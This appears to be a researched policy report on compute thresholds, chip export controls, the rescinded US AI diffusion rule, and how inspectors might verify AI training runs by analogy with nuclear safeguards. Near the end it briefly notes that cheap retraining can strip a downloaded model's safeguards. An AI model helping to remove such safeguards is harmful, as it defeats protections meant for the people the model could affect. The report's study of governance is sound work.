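Regulators often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, but they can know in advance how much computing the training run will use. Governments have therefore used the amount of computing, usually measured in arithmetic operations, as a rough guide to risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* gives about 2 × 10^21 operations for OpenAI's GPT-2 and 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. By 2024, 10^26 operations had become a common threshold for extra scrutiny, and regulators expected to raise it over time so that it applied only to a few leading models.

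Belfield's scheme would work roughly like this:

1. Chip companies and their customers report every sale of an advanced AI chip to a registry.
2. A developer notifies its government before a training run above the threshold and shows that the risk is acceptable. In time it might need a license.
3. Large data centers report how customers use their chips, and auditors check the reports.
4. Independent experts test the finished model before its release.
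5. A company or country that breaks the rules can't buy more advanced chips.

The scheme is plausible because few companies are involved. Belfield estimates that reports from just six (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start a registry. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the dual-use nuclear goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip, so the rules would not affect ordinary computing. But the scheme assumes that the best models will keep needing far more computing than others. It would be much weaker if training became very efficient, or if developers could spread training across many small sites.

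### A rule that ranked friendly countries

The US government came closest to a worldwide limit with its AI diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes the rule's three tiers of countries. The chip figures below are in Nvidia H100s, converted from the rule's technical units.

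| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea | Almost unrestricted | Generally available |
| 2 | Most of the world, including Israel, Singapore and some EU members | About 50,000 per country for 2025–27, with more for approved data centers | Only from companies based in tier 1, for storage in secure facilities |
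| 3 | China, Russia, Iran and others | Almost none | None |

The rule allowed national capability, but the government tried to keep it a generation behind. The rule rationed chips and restricted exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but it did not forbid anyone to train such models. Tier 2 companies could apply for extra chips if they accepted audits and strict security, but the government set their limits so that their clusters would stay about a year behind the size it thought the most advanced models would need.

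On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the rule would have burdened American companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Allies had protested, as Morrison Foerster notes, but so had the industry, which wanted to sell more chips. The episode shows that friendly countries resent a lower rank, but not that their resentment alone defeated the rule.

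A replacement has been slow to arrive. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau sent a new rule for White House review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March. The government formally repealed most of the diffusion rule only on 19 November 2026. These are the main controls that remain:

- Companies need a license to send advanced chips to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to firms based there. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that this follows the firm's headquarters, or its parent's, rather than the place of delivery.
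- For some of the chips that China wants, the bureau now considers applications case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse, under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). An independent laboratory must test every shipment, according to the Federal Register text.
- Exports to a wider group of countries also need a license, including, since November, Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries.
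- Data centers anywhere need a license to provide Chinese companies with significant computing power, and those already doing so have until February 2027 to get one.

None of these controls limits the size of a training run, and the November rule removed the export category for model weights. American policy now mostly concerns who may have chips, and above all whether China can get them. The European Union still presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer.

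### How fast a national cluster could reach the threshold

Suppose a country has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100. In practice the chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they achieve 40 percent of that speed. The cluster then performs

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second,

and reaches 10^26 in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same assumptions give very different times for other clusters.

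| Cluster | Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, in the United States | 550,000 | 5 days |
| One planned EU gigafactory | 100,000 | 29 days |
| A tier 2 country's basic allowance under the diffusion rule | 50,000 | 58 days |
| India's public computing program | 38,000 | 76 days |
| A $500 million national training program | 5,000 | 19 months |
| The cluster that trained South Korea's A.X K1 | 1,536 | 5 years |

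India could not easily do this, because its chips serve many users. On the other hand, newer chips are faster than an H100. Still, according to the table, a few of the largest national programs could cross the threshold within weeks, while most would need years.

A state that crosses 10^26 operations can still be far behind the leading developers. Belfield cites a forecast that the largest training runs could reach 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, a run that would take the 100,000-chip cluster about 160 years. If the limit rises with the leading models, national clusters of this size hardly threaten it. They matter much more if governments agree to stop at a fixed level, because a state outside the agreement could then overtake everyone who kept to it.

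### Why accommodation could weaken the limits

Because the United States and China hold most of the world's AI computing power, an agreement to stop at a fixed level would need the consent of only two governments and cover perhaps ten companies. Each additional country that builds a large cluster adds a government that could refuse to sign, refuse inspectors or leave later.

It also adds a site to inspect. Suppose an agency can make 20 surprise visits a year. The chance that it visits a particular large data center during a 29-day training run is about 15 percent if there are ten such centers, and less than 2 percent if there are 100. Random visits alone would catch few violations in either case, but the more sites there are, the more the agency has to rely on continuous monitoring equipment.

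Suppliers would lose leverage too. The main penalty in Belfield's scheme is to withhold new chips, which works because old ones soon become outdated. A state with 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden training run long before its chips became outdated. In nuclear policy, breakout means rushing to build a weapon before anyone can intervene. An enrichment plant sized for one large reactor could make enough material for a bomb in under two weeks, and a month-long training run leaves almost as little time to respond. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can be sure that a run of a given size will produce a dangerous model.

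The last worry is that selling chips to more buyers will lead to more diversion. American prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000–50,000 each, that is 3,200 to 5,300 chips, which would need one and a half to two and a half years to perform 10^26 operations. The US government is also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). But both cases involve private traders, and a government that has spent years negotiating for chips has more to lose by reselling them than private traders do. The risk of diversion is therefore a stronger reason to check customers than to refuse to supply national programs.

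### Why accommodation could strengthen them

States are more willing to accept inspections when they get something they want in return. NPT members get help with nuclear energy, and the UAE let Washington monitor its chips in order to receive them. A country that has no chips and no prospect of getting them gains little by joining a regime that limits their use.

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions without an acceptable alternative make the danger harder to see, because customers turn to smugglers, unmonitored local systems and cloud companies outside Western rules. The paper recommends letting people have the models and building safeguards into the chips that run them.

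Its evidence for this is mixed. It cites a survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or knew that their staff were using prohibited AI tools, but this tells us little about how governments behave. The smuggling case shows that export controls can be evaded, but it doesn't show that they fail overall. DeepSeek R1 is a better example. The Chinese company DeepSeek built it under American chip restrictions and published its weights in January 2025, so the restrictions did not prevent the release of a strong model that anyone could download. The paper accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities.

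The more practical argument concerns timing. Chips stay in service for years, and suppliers can add only some kinds of monitoring after delivery. A supplier that agrees to a sale can build monitoring in from the start, whereas one that refuses may later face a cluster it knows nothing about. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes three initial rules for new chips:

- They keep a signed record of any training run above a set size.
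- The most capable models run only on approved installations, so that nobody can secretly copy them.
- The chips regularly report that they are following the rules. If they miss a report they lose some capability, but they do not shut down.

This would create a new dependence, because owners would not fully control chips that a foreign authority could slow down. Even allies might refuse to buy them. The paper therefore suggests requiring several parties to approve any penalty and having bodies such as the African Union or Mercosur do the checking. Brazil and Argentina already inspect each other's nuclear plants in a similar way.

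Refusal is also less effective when a buyer can go elsewhere. When the Commerce Department dropped the diffusion rule, it warned the same day about using Huawei's AI chips, so it evidently took the Chinese alternative seriously. American suppliers cannot put monitors in a cluster built from Chinese chips.

The case for accommodation is easy to accept for clusters of a few thousand chips, which can't cross the threshold in any useful time. Refusing to supply them would cause resentment and protect very little. For clusters of 100,000 chips, suppliers have good reason to insist on monitoring before delivery. There are few such sites, and each needs at least 130 megawatts of electricity, so they are hard to hide.

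### What inspectors would have to measure

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage that AI inspectors lack, because all the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must leave it in the product or the tails. A plant making a year's fuel for one large reactor takes in about 1,630 kilograms of uranium-235, of which about 1,000 should leave in the fuel and 630 in the tails. An implosion weapon contains about 23 kilograms, or 1.4 percent of that intake. Inspectors must therefore measure very accurately, but they know what to look for. They can also seal containers, install cameras and test dust for traces of highly enriched uranium.

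A finished computation leaves nothing to weigh. Inspectors would have to combine several kinds of evidence.

| What inspectors need to know | Closest equivalent in enrichment | Possible tool | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Counting and sealing containers | A registry, spot checks and timed signals | Congress is considering a tracking law |
| Whether thousands of them work together | How the centrifuges connect | Limits on the speed of links between chips | Proposed |
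| Whether a chip is doing undeclared work | Cameras | Random puzzles that a busy chip answers late | Proposed |
| How much computing a run has used | Weighing the uranium | A signed record from the chip | Still a research problem at scale |
| What the model can do | Measuring the enrichment level | Tests by outside experts | In use |

Timed signals are the simplest of the new tools. A trusted computer sends a chip a coded message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers of the computer, allowing for the round trip. A distant chip therefore cannot appear to be nearby, although network delays can make a nearby chip look distant.

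The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, could require such signals. In March 2026, the chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

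The bill would also let the Commerce Department choose weaker methods, such as "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who expects an audit could move the evidence beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits to prevent this. Even reliable tracking would show only where a chip is, not what it is computing.

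Secure hardware could help with that, but most current versions protect ordinary processors rather than AI chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites tests in which AI chips ran models about 12 times faster on average, so protected processors are practical mainly for small models.

Owners will also want to protect their secrets, as Brazil did when it put panels around its centrifuges. Belfield suggests that inspectors could examine only a few randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering. Wasil and colleagues describe how, under the START I arms treaty, American and Russian inspectors kept permanent watch outside certain missile factories and checked every vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Inspectors at a data center's gate could similarly count the racks going in and out without seeing what the chips were doing.

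A host can always stop inspections, as Russia did in 2022 with American inspections under a later arms treaty. Expelling inspectors at least warns other governments that something may be wrong, but if a training run takes 29 days, they would have to act quickly.

### Running a model instead of training one

Most governments say they want computing power mainly to run models. In principle, inspectors could tell a cluster built for that purpose from one built for training. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly over very fast links. Running one requires only enough linked chips to hold a single copy, such as 64 for Kimi K3, and separate copies do not need to communicate. A supplier could therefore sell chips in groups of 64 with slow connections between the groups. Such a cluster could run models for officials but would be poorly suited to training.

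The distinction between training a model and using it to answer users is becoming less clear. Some training now consists largely of having a model attempt problems repeatedly and learn from the results, and making those attempts takes the same kind of computation as answering users.

A cluster can also be used for harm without training any models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about thirty organizations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic's coding tool did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The attackers had not trained a model, so no training threshold would have applied to them. Anthropic noticed the campaign because the group was using its service, and would not have seen it if the group had run an open model on a national cluster.

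Limits on training weaken as models take less computing to train. If better methods keep halving the computing needed about every eight months, a model that takes a month to train on 100,000 chips today will take a month on about 12,500 of the same chips in two years and on 1,600 in four, about the size of the cluster that trained South Korea's A.X K1. To keep a particular capability out of reach, regulators would have to lower the threshold every year, although they planned to raise it to cover only the leading developers. A limit on computing can therefore delay the spread of a capability by some years but cannot prevent it.

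Open weights can shorten even that delay, because a state that downloads a model does not need to repeat the training. The diffusion rule dealt with this by exempting published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. With open models only months behind, the rule would have controlled little more than the newest closed models. No threshold would catch the retraining that removes a downloaded model's safeguards, because it takes so little computing power.

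Once a dangerous model is public, governments can limit only the computing power used to run it. A rule covering every installation of 64 chips would apply to many universities and ordinary companies, and inspectors could not watch them all.
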